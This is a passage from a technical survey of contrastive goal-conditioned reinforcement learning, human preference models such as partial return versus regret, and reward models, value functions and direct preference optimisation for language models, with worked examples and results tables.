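$$Q_g^\pi(s,a) = Z(s,a)\,\bar p(g \mid s,a),$$

where $\bar p$ is the distribution of future states given that the robot has survived until then. Their method, Safe-CRL, makes two corrections. It gives less weight in the critic's loss to actions soon followed by failure, since otherwise a few steps before a fall count as much as a long safe walk. It also trains a small network to predict $Z$ and adds $\log Z$ to the score that the actor tries to raise. In the example, this lowers the score of the second action by 3.9. The only new information is whether each episode ended in failure.

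The researchers tested Safe-CRL on 12 simulated tasks, most with slippery ground to make falls more common. On average, the robots spent more time at the goal than with the uncorrected method on all 12 tasks, although the gain was small on three. On one humanoid task with pits to avoid, the average rose from 8 to 474 of 1,000 steps. The robots also survived longer on every task. On five tasks they reached the goal less often than with the uncorrected method, but stayed there longer when they did.

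Removing the corrections one at a time showed that the second does most of the work. These are average steps at the goal, with networks of 16 layers:

| Version | Humanoid, open ground | Ant, large maze | Ant, hardest pits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 14 | 90 | 99 |
| Weighted loss only | 28 | 91 | 113 |
| $\log Z$ only | 289 | 337 | 271 |
| Both | 297 | 353 | 313 |

Safe-CRL cannot help with harm that doesn't end the episode, such as scratched furniture. It also counts an episode that timed out as one the robot survived, which may be too optimistic.

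### Recordings from someone who knew more

Contrastive learning can also produce misleading values when the recordings come from an expert who sensed something the agent cannot. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) describes a corridor beside a lava field where the wind sometimes pushes a walker into the lava. The expert feels the wind and steps forward only when it is safe. Nearly every recorded step forward therefore leads to the goal, so the critic gives stepping forward a high value.

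If the wind is safe half of the time, an agent that cannot feel it and always steps forward will end up in the lava on half of its steps. The recordings cannot show this because they include the results of stepping forward only in the half of cases where the expert chose it. In the other half, stepping forward might always or never have been safe, so the true chance of a safe step could be anything from 0.5 to 1. Huang and colleagues train a pessimistic model of what would have happened, constrained to be consistent with the recordings, and use the futures it generates as positive examples. This raised success rates substantially on tasks of this kind. An agent that gathers its own data doesn't need the correction, because the wind cannot influence its choices.

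### Very deep networks

Most reinforcement learning for robots uses networks of two to five layers, and adding more layers has often helped little. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found that contrastive reinforcement learning is an exception. They trained it in fast simulators with networks of 4 to 64 layers, and in a few cases up to 1,024. To keep training stable, they used standard techniques from other fields, such as residual connections, which let each block of layers make a small change to its input.

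Agents with deeper networks spent two to five times as long at the goal as agents with 4-layer networks on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times as long in long mazes, and more than 50 times as long on tasks with a humanoid. The largest ratios are partly due to poor results at 4 layers, where the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal. With 16 layers it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. The deep version beat all the other methods on 8 of 10 tasks.

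Depth helped more than width. On three tasks, networks with 8 narrow layers did better than networks with 4 layers eight times as wide, despite having far fewer parameters. Larger batches also began to help once the networks were deep. Wang and colleagues suggest that the loss partly explains this, because classification may be easier to scale than predicting a numerical value. A deeper critic mattered more than a deeper actor on two of three tasks, but the actor mattered more in one maze, which suggests that turning a good value function into good actions can be the harder part.

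### Rivals and extensions

*Survival learning* may soon overtake contrastive reinforcement learning as the best method of this kind. Its critic predicts how many steps the agent will take to reach the goal by estimating, for each future step, the chance that the agent arrives then if it has not arrived before. The critic can also learn from attempts that never reached the goal, since reaching it would have taken longer than the recording. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained this way rush to the goal. A humanoid reached its goal in every attempt, but it lunged and fell on arrival, so it spent almost no time there. Requiring it to match the goal for 32 steps in a row taught it to slow down, and it then spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps at the goal.

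With 32 layers, this method clearly beat contrastive reinforcement learning with up to 64 layers on 7 of 12 tasks. It did worse on one, a difficult pushing task where the arm rarely touched the cube by chance. In a maze enlarged to four times its size, it still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, while the contrastive method fell below 30 per cent. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues partly blame InfoNCE, which spreads all states apart even when they are similar. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

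Park, Son and colleagues keep the contrastive loss and add planning to handle long tasks. Their critic places states on a sphere and learns a rotation that represents a typical stretch of time. To plan a route, the program rotates the goal once for each stage, spaces points evenly between the current state and the rotated goal, and rotates each point back. The agent then pursues the farthest of these waypoints that its critic rates as reachable. The program also chooses how many waypoints to use; versions with a fixed number made little progress on the tallest tower.

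In simulation, without any rewards or demonstrations, the method learned to stack eight cubes by applying forces to them directly and five cubes with a gripper. Most of the other methods never succeeded on the gripper tasks. The method's success is also evidence that a single value estimate becomes unreliable when the goal is very far away, and that some planning is useful in such cases.

A goal can also be a written instruction. *PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a large robot model to copy recorded actions and, at the same time, to match each state and action with the instruction for its task. Every step of a recording has the same instruction, so there is no later goal to sample. Instead, a step with $k$ steps left gets the weight $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a step 100 steps before the end counts about 37 per cent as much as the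 last one. This weighting assumes that every recording ends in success and that the time left in it is the time the task needs.

Because the offset in InfoNCE does not depend on the goal, it does no harm when the model compares instructions for a given action. It does do harm when the model chooses between actions, so Zhang and colleagues are only partly right to call it harmless. But their method also trains by comparing different actions under one instruction, which should remove most of the problem. The model outperformed earlier ones on several simulated benchmarks and 14 real tasks, with the largest gains on long tasks and new instructions.

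### Tasks that are not goals

All these methods require someone to state the task as an outcome and decide what that outcome includes. If the goal is a complete state, the agent must match the angle of every joint as well as the position of the block. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the four-legged robot only a position to reach, and later studies often define goals by a few chosen features too. Choosing those features is part of specifying the task, much as writing a reward function would be.

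A critic that covers all goals can in principle evaluate other tasks too. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine point out that an agent that can predict its future states can also estimate its expected reward. If $r(g)$ is the reward for entering state $g$, then

$$Q_r^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim p(g)}\left[e^{f^*(s,a,g)}\,r(g)\right].$$

But this is the value under the policy that collected the data, which was pursuing other goals. Acting on it gives one round of improvement, and further improvement requires new data or C-learning's recursion. Someone also has to supply $r$, so the problem of learning a reward remains.

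Many requirements concern how an agent reaches the outcome. A robot might carry a full cup to a shelf by a fast route that spills some of the water, or by a slow one that keeps the cup level. If the goal specifies only the cup's position, the critic favours the fast route. The designer could add the water level to the goal, but would have to anticipate that requirement and others, such as noise, energy use and people in the way. Someone who watched both attempts could pick the better one without listing these requirements.

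## Preferences read as judgements of decisions

A person who watches two clips of a robot carrying a cup may well give a lower rating to the one that ends with the cup tilting, even if no water has spilled yet. That judgement accounts for what comes next, as a value or an advantage does. If people usually judge like this, a model trained with the standard preference loss does not learn a reward, and an agent may be able to act on the learned score without planning.

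### Teachers who look ahead

In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988), Tesauro taught a neural network to play backgammon from an expert's choices of move. Tesauro considered choices easier to collect than numerical scores, because experts seldom think in absolute scores. The network received two board positions that a player could reach with the same roll, and learned to output 1 if the first was better and 0 if the second was. It had two halves with matching weights. Each half reduced one position to a single number, and the output depended on the difference between the two numbers, as in the Bradley–Terry model. After training, the program needs only one half to play. It scores every position it can reach and moves to the best one.

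The expert was Tesauro, who had played both sides of 400 games. In the largest and hardest category of test positions, the network chose Tesauro's move 65 per cent of the time. An earlier network, which had learned from scores for single moves and had about 27 times as many weights, matched his move 58 per cent of the time. The new program won 64 per cent of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, and 42 per cent against Tesauro. Its scores work as values because Tesauro had already considered where each move would lead, but they also reflect his misjudgements. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* explains that he later built a program that learned values by temporal differences instead, partly to compare the two approaches.

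*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method in which a trainer presses one key to approve and another to disapprove while an agent acts. The agent learns to predict this feedback for each state and action. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback and ignores any feedback that might follow later. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already weighed an action's long-term effects, so the agent does not need to add up future feedback.

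This made learning fast. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while the other methods in the comparison cleared five or fewer. But methods that searched for a good policy over thousands of games eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

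Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal without crossing green cells. For two rounds, the dog crossed the green cells, took a safe detour or took the shortest safe route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People rated each step from −50 to 50, and these are the average ratings for the first step of that last round:

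| Dog's earlier behaviour | Rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green cells | 9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

The step earned praise only when it was an improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as the advantage of the action under the agent's *current* policy. In the corridor, such a trainer gives a coin-tossing agent 0.288 for going right from cell 3, but gives 0 for the same step to an agent that always goes right. Their algorithm, COACH, puts the feedback $f$ straight into the policy gradient:

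$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Subtracting any function of the state from $Q$ does not change the expected gradient, so the gradient remains correct on average. The agent needs no value network because the trainer's feedback takes its place. A trainer can also stop praising a step once the agent has mastered it, whereas a TAMER agent can unlearn a behaviour when praise for it fades. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH that spreads each piece of feedback over several recent steps also converges when the feedback equals the current advantage.

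### Counting rewards or judging decisions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, applied a similar idea to pairs of clips. Their standard of comparison is optimal behaviour, not the agent's current policy. A person tends to prefer the clip with less regret:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\right), \qquad \text{regret}(\tau) = -\sum_{t} A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

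If there is no chance or discounting, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_T)\right].$$

Besides the partial return, the formula includes how good the situation is at the start and end of the clip.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, a car that was about to crash gets away with a scrape. Suppose a crash costs 100, a scrape costs 1, nothing else matters, and the first car can no longer stop:

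| | Heads for the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Value at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

Someone who counts only the rewards in each clip prefers the first. The regret model predicts a preference for the second, which I think most readers would share.

In the corridor, going right and going left from cell 1 both earn 0, so a judge who counts rewards picks each with probability 0.5. Going right has regret 0 and going left has regret 0.1539, so a judge who compares regrets picks right with probability $\sigma(0.1539) \approx 0.538$. This preference is weak because the difference in regret is small compared with the judge's noise. If every reward were ten times as large, the probability would be 0.82. The two models give the same probabilities when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the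 task and involve no chance.

The two judges disagree further when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble wins some amount or loses 10 with equal probability. If a win earns 11, gambling is optimal, so the regret judge prefers a clip of a lost gamble to a clip of the safe action. If a win earns 9, the same judge prefers the safe action to a winning gamble. A judge who counts rewards prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases. People probably don't ignore luck as completely as the regret judge does. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is asked.

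### What regret preferences determine

Suppose a regret judge compares every possible pair of clips of some fixed length, as often as we like. Knox and colleagues proved that any reward function and discount factor that predict these choices exactly have the same optimal policies as the true ones. The proof goes as follows:

1. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the clip is optimal.
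2. The clips that no other clip beats are therefore exactly the optimal ones.
3. Between them, these clips contain every optimal action in every state, which is all one needs to know to list the optimal policies.
4. A reward that reproduces the judge's choices reproduces this top group, and so has the same optimal policies.

Only the order of the clips matters, so the result holds even for a judge who never makes a mistake.

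Partial return has no such guarantee, because of the gaps described earlier for error-free judges and added constants. Knox and colleagues add a third gap. When clips are one step long, the choices do not depend on the discount factor, though the best policy may. In the corridor with a second exit worth 0.5 at the left end, an agent in cell 0 should walk to the far exit if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and leave by the near one if $\gamma$ is 0.7. The one-step comparisons of reward are the same in both cases.

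However, the theorem guarantees only the right policies for one environment, not the right reward. Shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, so regret preferences, however many are collected, cannot distinguish a reward of 1 for reaching the exit from a reward equal to the optimal advantages. If the controls were swapped, only the first would still reward the right behaviour.

The regret model also requires the judge, rather than the agent, to do the planning. To count rewards in the corridor, a judge only has to notice when the agent reaches the exit, but to judge regret, they have to know the way to the exit from every cell. A judge who wrongly believes the exit is to the left will mislead the agent with nearly every answer. Knox and colleagues state that the model assumes people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in areas where they have little expertise.

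### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues studied how people choose by recruiting participants online and teaching them a game on a 10-by-10 grid. The instructions said that a van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and loses $1 or $2 for each step, depending on the road surface, with small additions for coins and deductions for roadblocks. Participants played practice rounds and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips each. The researchers dropped people who failed a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

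Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and check which predicted people's choices better. The average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the partial return model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 54 per cent, and the regret model about 57 per cent. Regret predicted the choices better, though neither model did very well. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's situation improved more, with a correlation of about 0.3.

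The choice of preference model also affected how well agents performed. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, a reward learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than one learned under partial return. With 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal driving, although regret usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected part of the data solely to help the partial return model. Without that data, the partial return model produced agents that did worse than random movement.

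This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, but weaker evidence for regret in particular. The game had no random events, so the study could not test whether people ignore luck. The participants had also just learned the rules and rewards, so they knew more than most people who judge a robot or a chatbot. However, Knox and colleagues designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route, so the conditions did not entirely favour the regret model.

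Learning a reward under the regret model is awkward because calculating regret requires $V^*$, which changes whenever training changes the reward. Solving the task again after every update would take far too long. Knox and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, prepared a collection of policies in advance, and calculated how much of each feature each policy would accumulate from every state. They could then quickly compute every policy's value for any set of weights, and they used roughly the best of these values in place of $V^*$. This works in a small grid, but it would be hard to extend to a task with images and a neural network reward.

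### An advantage mistaken for a reward

What happens if people judge by regret but researchers use the standard method anyway? In their 2023 sequel, Knox and colleagues point out that both models have the form

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{A} g(s,a) - \sum_{B} g(s,a)\right).$$

The loss fits $g$ to people's choices, whatever researchers call $g$. The function approximates the reward if people add up rewards, and the optimal advantage if they judge by regret. In the second case, a researcher who then runs policy optimisation on $g$ treats an advantage as a reward.

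Using an exact advantage function as a reward is harmless, because it is the true reward shaped with $V^*$, though it makes policy optimisation unnecessary. This may help to explain why the method of Christiano and colleagues worked so well even if people do not judge as it assumes, and why some of its learned rewards seemed to reflect likely future outcomes.

The trouble starts with errors in the *level* of the scores. Add 0.1 to every advantage in the corridor, which changes no choice between clips of equal length:

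| Cell | "Left" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0271 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.0539 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.071 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.09 | 0.1 |

An agent that takes the action with the highest score still goes right in every cell. An agent that treats the scores as rewards and maximises their undiscounted sum never exits. Walking from cell 0 to the exit would earn it 0.4, but each step into the wall earns 0.0271, so 15 of those steps earn more than 0.4, and the total keeps growing. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, walking to the exit is worth more (0.34) than staying at the wall forever (0.27).

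Knox and colleagues predicted that the outcome would depend on the loops in the environment, which are sequences of steps that return to their starting state. If the scores around some loop add up to more than zero, an undiscounted agent will go round it forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will try to end the task. Either bias can be right or wrong, depending on whether the true reward makes finishing worthwhile.

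To test this, they ran 1,080 experiments on 90 small grid worlds, with 10, 100 or 1,000 artificial regret preferences, clips of one or two steps, and judges with and without noise. Treating the scores as rewards changed the return, compared with acting on them directly, in only 75 experiments. The difference went in the predicted direction in 73 of these, and both agents did nearly as well as possible in the other two. The mistake therefore rarely mattered, and it sometimes helped, when an accidental bias towards finishing suited the task.

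The researchers also describe a partial remedy. When a task ends, the program treats the agent as staying in the final state and taking further steps that always score 0, and clips can include some of these steps. In the corridor, one two-step clip might exit from cell 3 and then wait, while another goes right twice from cell 1. Every action in both is optimal, so a regret judge has no preference. With the extra 0.1, the first clip scores 0.1 and the second 0.2, and the model wrongly predicts a 52.5 per cent chance that the judge will pick the second. Training can now reduce this error by removing the extra 0.1. In 30 grid worlds, including such steps moved the best score in each state closer to zero, though not all the way.

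One could instead subtract the highest score in each state from every score in that state, which made the two ways of acting identical in all 90 worlds. Knox and colleagues advise against it because it would ruin the scores if people had in fact been counting rewards. In cell 3 of the corridor, the score for going right would still differ from the score for going left, but the agent could no longer tell how reaching cell 3 compares with staying elsewhere.

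That asymmetry matters when we don't know whether the judges look ahead or score only the immediate reward. A method that learns a reward and then plans can work with either kind of judge, provided the level of the scores is about right, but a method that acts directly on the scores needs judges who look ahead, because left and right earn the same immediate reward in most of the corridor.

### Replacing the advantage with the policy

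Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, accept the regret model and skip both the reward and the advantage. They assume, as AIRL does, that the ideal policy maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness. If the bonus has weight $\lambda$,

$$A^*(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi^*(a \mid s).$$

They substitute this into the regret model, discounting later steps of the clip, and train the policy itself on the recorded choices:

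$$L(\pi) = -\log\sigma\left(\lambda\sum_{\tau^+}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \lambda\sum_{\tau^-}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right),$$

where $\tau^+$ is the preferred clip and $\tau^-$ the rejected one. This is the contrastive loss again, with the discounted log-probability of a clip's actions as its score. When both clips are one step long and start in the same state, and the policy is tied to a reference policy, it becomes direct preference optimisation, a popular method for language models.

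Suppose the judge prefers right in cell 1 of the corridor with probability 0.538. If $\lambda$ is 1, the policy that best fits comparisons of these two steps also goes right with probability 0.538. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the bonus for randomness is smaller and the best-fitting policy goes right with probability 0.82, so the same weak preference leads to more decisive behaviour.

Using a policy also removes the problem with the level of the scores, because adding 0.1 to every log-probability would multiply every probability by about 1.105, and they would no longer add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences from a regret judge lead to the optimal policy. They also prove that the learned policy is always optimal for *some* reward, however little data there is. The second guarantee is weak, because any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal, in this sense,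 for a reward equal to $\lambda$ times its own log-probabilities.

With limited data, many policies fit the choices equally well, and some often take actions that appear in no recording. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's score by a factor below 1. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, the chosen clip scores −10 and the rejected clip scores −12. Raising both scores by 2 leaves their difference at 2, so the original loss does not change. With a factor of 0.5, the difference rises from $-10+6=-4$ to $-8+5=-3$ and the loss falls, so training favours policies that make the recorded actions more likely.

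The main experiments compared contrastive preference learning with a method that learns a reward from the same preferences and then optimises it with IQL, the temporal-difference method mentioned earlier. They used six simulated robot-arm tasks and 64-step clips from recordings of policies that succeeded about half of the time. When the agent received exact positions and each clip appeared in only one comparison, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks. When the agent received images, the two methods did about equally well with few comparisons, and contrastive preference learning did better on four tasks when every clip was compared with every other. It trained in 10.2 hours, while the other method took 16.5, and it had less than a quarter as many parameters.

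These tests say nothing about whether people judge by regret, because a program produced the labels from an expert agent's estimated advantages. Hejna and colleagues also ran a smaller test with human preferences on two simulated walking robots. To stretch the few labels, they first trained a model to predict which of two whole clips a person would prefer, and used it to label many more pairs. In this table, a score of 100 is expert level:

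| Recordings | Human choices | Reward model, then IQL | Transformer reward model, then IQL | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, average and expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, from a learning agent | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, average and expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, from a learning agent | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The contrastive method was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest it did badly on the second because a single person had labelled that dataset using rules planned in advance, which may not have matched regret. If so, the method depends heavily on the judge. It also requires the judge's discount factor, which people are unlikely to be able to state, and long clips take up a lot of memory.

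### Learning a value from a judge of rewards

How people judge and what the agent learns are separate questions. Inverse preference learning (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) still assumes that people judge behaviour by adding up rewards, but it trains a $Q$ function directly. It replaces the reward in the usual preference loss with the reward that $Q$ implies, $r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$, so it needs no separate reward network.

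Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, use the same expression differently. They do train a reward model $\hat r$, but they note that preferences determine only differences in total reward between trajectories. Three quite different rewards explained the choice between the two corridor clips discussed earlier, for example. Temporal-difference learning nevertheless trusts the reward of every single step. Kang and Oh instead ask only that $Q$ reproduce the differences in totals, by minimising

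$$\left(\left[r_Q(\tau)-r_Q(\tau')\right] - \left[\hat r(\tau)-\hat r(\tau')\right]\right)^2$$

over pairs of trajectories, where each term is a sum over steps. Errors in the reward model that cancel within a trajectory then do no harm. The method beat earlier ones on simulated control tasks and varied less between runs, and replacing the usual temporal-difference loss with this one accounted for a good part of the improvement.

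The combinations so far are:

| What people compare | Method learns a reward | Method learns a value, advantage or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | Christiano and colleagues | Inverse preference learning; Kang and Oh |
| Regret | Knox and colleagues, 2022 | Acting on the learned advantage; contrastive preference learning; PAWS |

### Changing the question, or the model

Researchers can try to influence how people judge instead of guessing it. Christiano and colleagues did so informally when they told people to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Hatgis-Kessell and co-authors tested three methods in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They showed people the partial return or regret of each clip, trained them to judge by one or the other, or reworded the question. All three made people's choices fit the intended model significantly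 better. Showing the numbers has little practical use, because anyone who can calculate them already knows the reward. Training and wording are more promising. For example, a designer could teach people to judge by regret in a task with known rewards and then ask them about a task whose rewards are unknown.

Another option is to show people where a decision leads. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) display the path a simulated car or robot is about to take, and a person takes over if it looks dangerous. The program treats the takeover as a preference for the person's action over the agent's, both in the current state and in the next few predicted states, and trains the policy with a one-step version of the contrastive loss. With too few predicted states, the agent learns nothing about the dangerous states ahead, but with too many, the program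 applies the correction where the person would have acted differently. The study did not test the regret model, but a person who sees the predicted path no longer has to work out the consequences of an action unaided.

*SP3O* (2026) models the judge in a way that falls between partial return and regret. Its score includes the action values of the policy under evaluation, so the judge has to understand what will happen if the agent keeps following its current policy, but does not need to know the optimal behaviour. This makes the judge more like COACH's trainer. It may be more realistic to expect this of a judge, although the scores become outdated as the policy improves.

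Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, keep the regret model for performance and add separate labels for safety. People choose the better of two clips and mark each clip as safe or unsafe. A single preference cannot express both judgements, because a fast clip with a near miss might win the comparison and still be unacceptable. The policy learns from the choices through the contrastive loss, measured relative to a reference policy, while a constraint pushes it towards safe clips and away from unsafe ones. On simulated control tasks, the method produced safe policies with high returns and outperformed methods that had access to the true rewards and costs.

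*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to text. It argues that a person who rejects an answer has usually imagined a better one. It scores each answer by how far it falls short of what an optimal decision would have achieved in the same context.

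## Rewards and values in language models trained on preferences

A language model writes an answer by choosing one *token* after another, each a word or part of a word. Developers who train it on people's preferences can treat the answer as a single decision or as hundreds of small ones, and this choice determines whether a score for an answer is also a value.

### One action or many

At the answer level, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. There is only one decision, so the reward and $Q$ are equal. At the token level, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. Usually only the last token brings a reward, so $Q$ ranks the options for earlier tokens but the reward does not.

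Suppose a model has to calculate 12 × 15. For simplicity, each line of the answer counts as one token. The model opens with either "Split", which works out 12 × 10 first, or "Guess", and chooses each opening half the time. It gets the right result 80 per cent of the time after Split and 20 per cent of the time after Guess. A right result earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns 0. At the answer level, there are four possible answers, each with a $Q$ of 1 or 0. At the token level, both openings earn a reward of 0, but under this model $Q$ is 0.8 for Split and 0.2 for Guess.

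The standard reward model is a language model with an extra output that maps a prompt $x$ and a complete answer $y$ to one number, $r(x,y)$. It learns from pairs of complete answers through the Bradley–Terry loss. PPO then treats this number as the reward for the last token and trains a separate value network to predict it from each earlier point in the answer. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) notes a mismatch between the reward model, which treats the whole answer as one action, and PPO, which treats each token as an action.

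Many developers no longer need a learned reward model for mathematics and code, because a program can check the result. *CLIPO* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mainstream way to train reasoning. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this training, also drops the value network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, every token in that answer gets an advantage of 1.73, even if the answer began with a guess.

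Few other tasks have such a checker. Developers train language models against learned reward models, and also use reward models to label preference pairs, filter training data, and pick the best of several answers (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*).

### Scoring half-written answers

A reward model can also steer a language model as it writes, without retraining it. At each step, this method multiplies the language model's probability for a token by $e^{\text{score}}$, where the score is the reward model's output for the text up to and including that token. ARGS, an early method of this kind, used a reward model trained only on complete answers.

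Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that such a model may give half-written answers any scores whatever. The training loss contains only the scores of complete answers, so nothing constrains the others. These three reward models all give 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, and so have the same loss:

| Score of "Split" | Score of "Guess" | Chance that the steered model opens with "Split" |
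|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −2 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 65% |

The first gives no guidance until the last token, and the second steers the model towards guessing.

A real network computes all these scores with the same parameters, so they are not completely unconstrained. But Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that they are poor in practice. Seven standard reward models picked the better of two complete answers 84 to 94 per cent of the time, but only 48 to 60 per cent of the time when they saw just the first half of each answer. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Despite the paper's title, an ordinary reward model is not a value function unless it is trained as one.

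Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on prefixes. They cut both answers in a pair to the same length and assume the better answer has the better prefix. This is often false for a single pair, but with enough data the errors average out. The difference between two prefixes' scores becomes the log-odds that an answer starting with the first is preferred to one starting with the second. In the example, a Bradley–Terry judge prefers an answer that opens with Split to one that opens with Guess 64 per cent of the time, so the two scores differ by 0.57.

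On a Reddit summarisation task, a separate reward model gave the summaries an average score of −0.11 without guidance, 1.57 with ARGS and 2.36 with prefix training. Part of the gain over ARGS came from sampling tokens. When prefix training always took the highest-scoring token, as ARGS does, it scored 2.06. PPO reached 2.41, but it had to train the language model itself. On a dialogue task, the improvement was within the margin of error, and picking the best of ten complete answers worked much better than any form of steering.

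Another remedy is to learn a value function for unfinished text. In controlled decoding, the language model completes many half-written answers, a reward model scores the results, and another network learns to predict those scores. Developers have to repeat this for every new language model, because the value of unfinished text depends on which model completes it. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead gives unfinished text the score of its best possible completion. Split and Guess then both score 1, since either can lead to the right result. This score suits a program that will find the best completion, but it is misleading for one that will soon go back to sampling from the unguided model.

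Nikulkov adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$\left(r(x,y_{1:k}) - r(x,y)\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(r(x,y_{1:k}) - r(x,y_{1:k+1})\right)^2,$$

where $y_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the answer. Training changes only the earlier score in each. The first term pulls it towards the final score, and the second pulls it towards the next one, as in temporal-difference learning. With the largest model, accuracy halfway through rose from 60 to 89 per cent, and accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 94. When a model listing Fibonacci numbers wrote 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at that token and partly recovered as the later numbers turned out right. The same network can also replace the separate value network in PPO, which cut peak memory use by 27 per cent without making the trained language model worse.

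### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from 2023, removes the reward network altogether. It starts from the usual aim of preference training, which is a high reward without straying far from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model as it was before this stage:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

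The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty for straying. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. That divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

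Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a judge compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

$$L(\pi) = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

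where $y^+$ is the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The program trains the language model directly on this loss. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the model's *implicit reward*.

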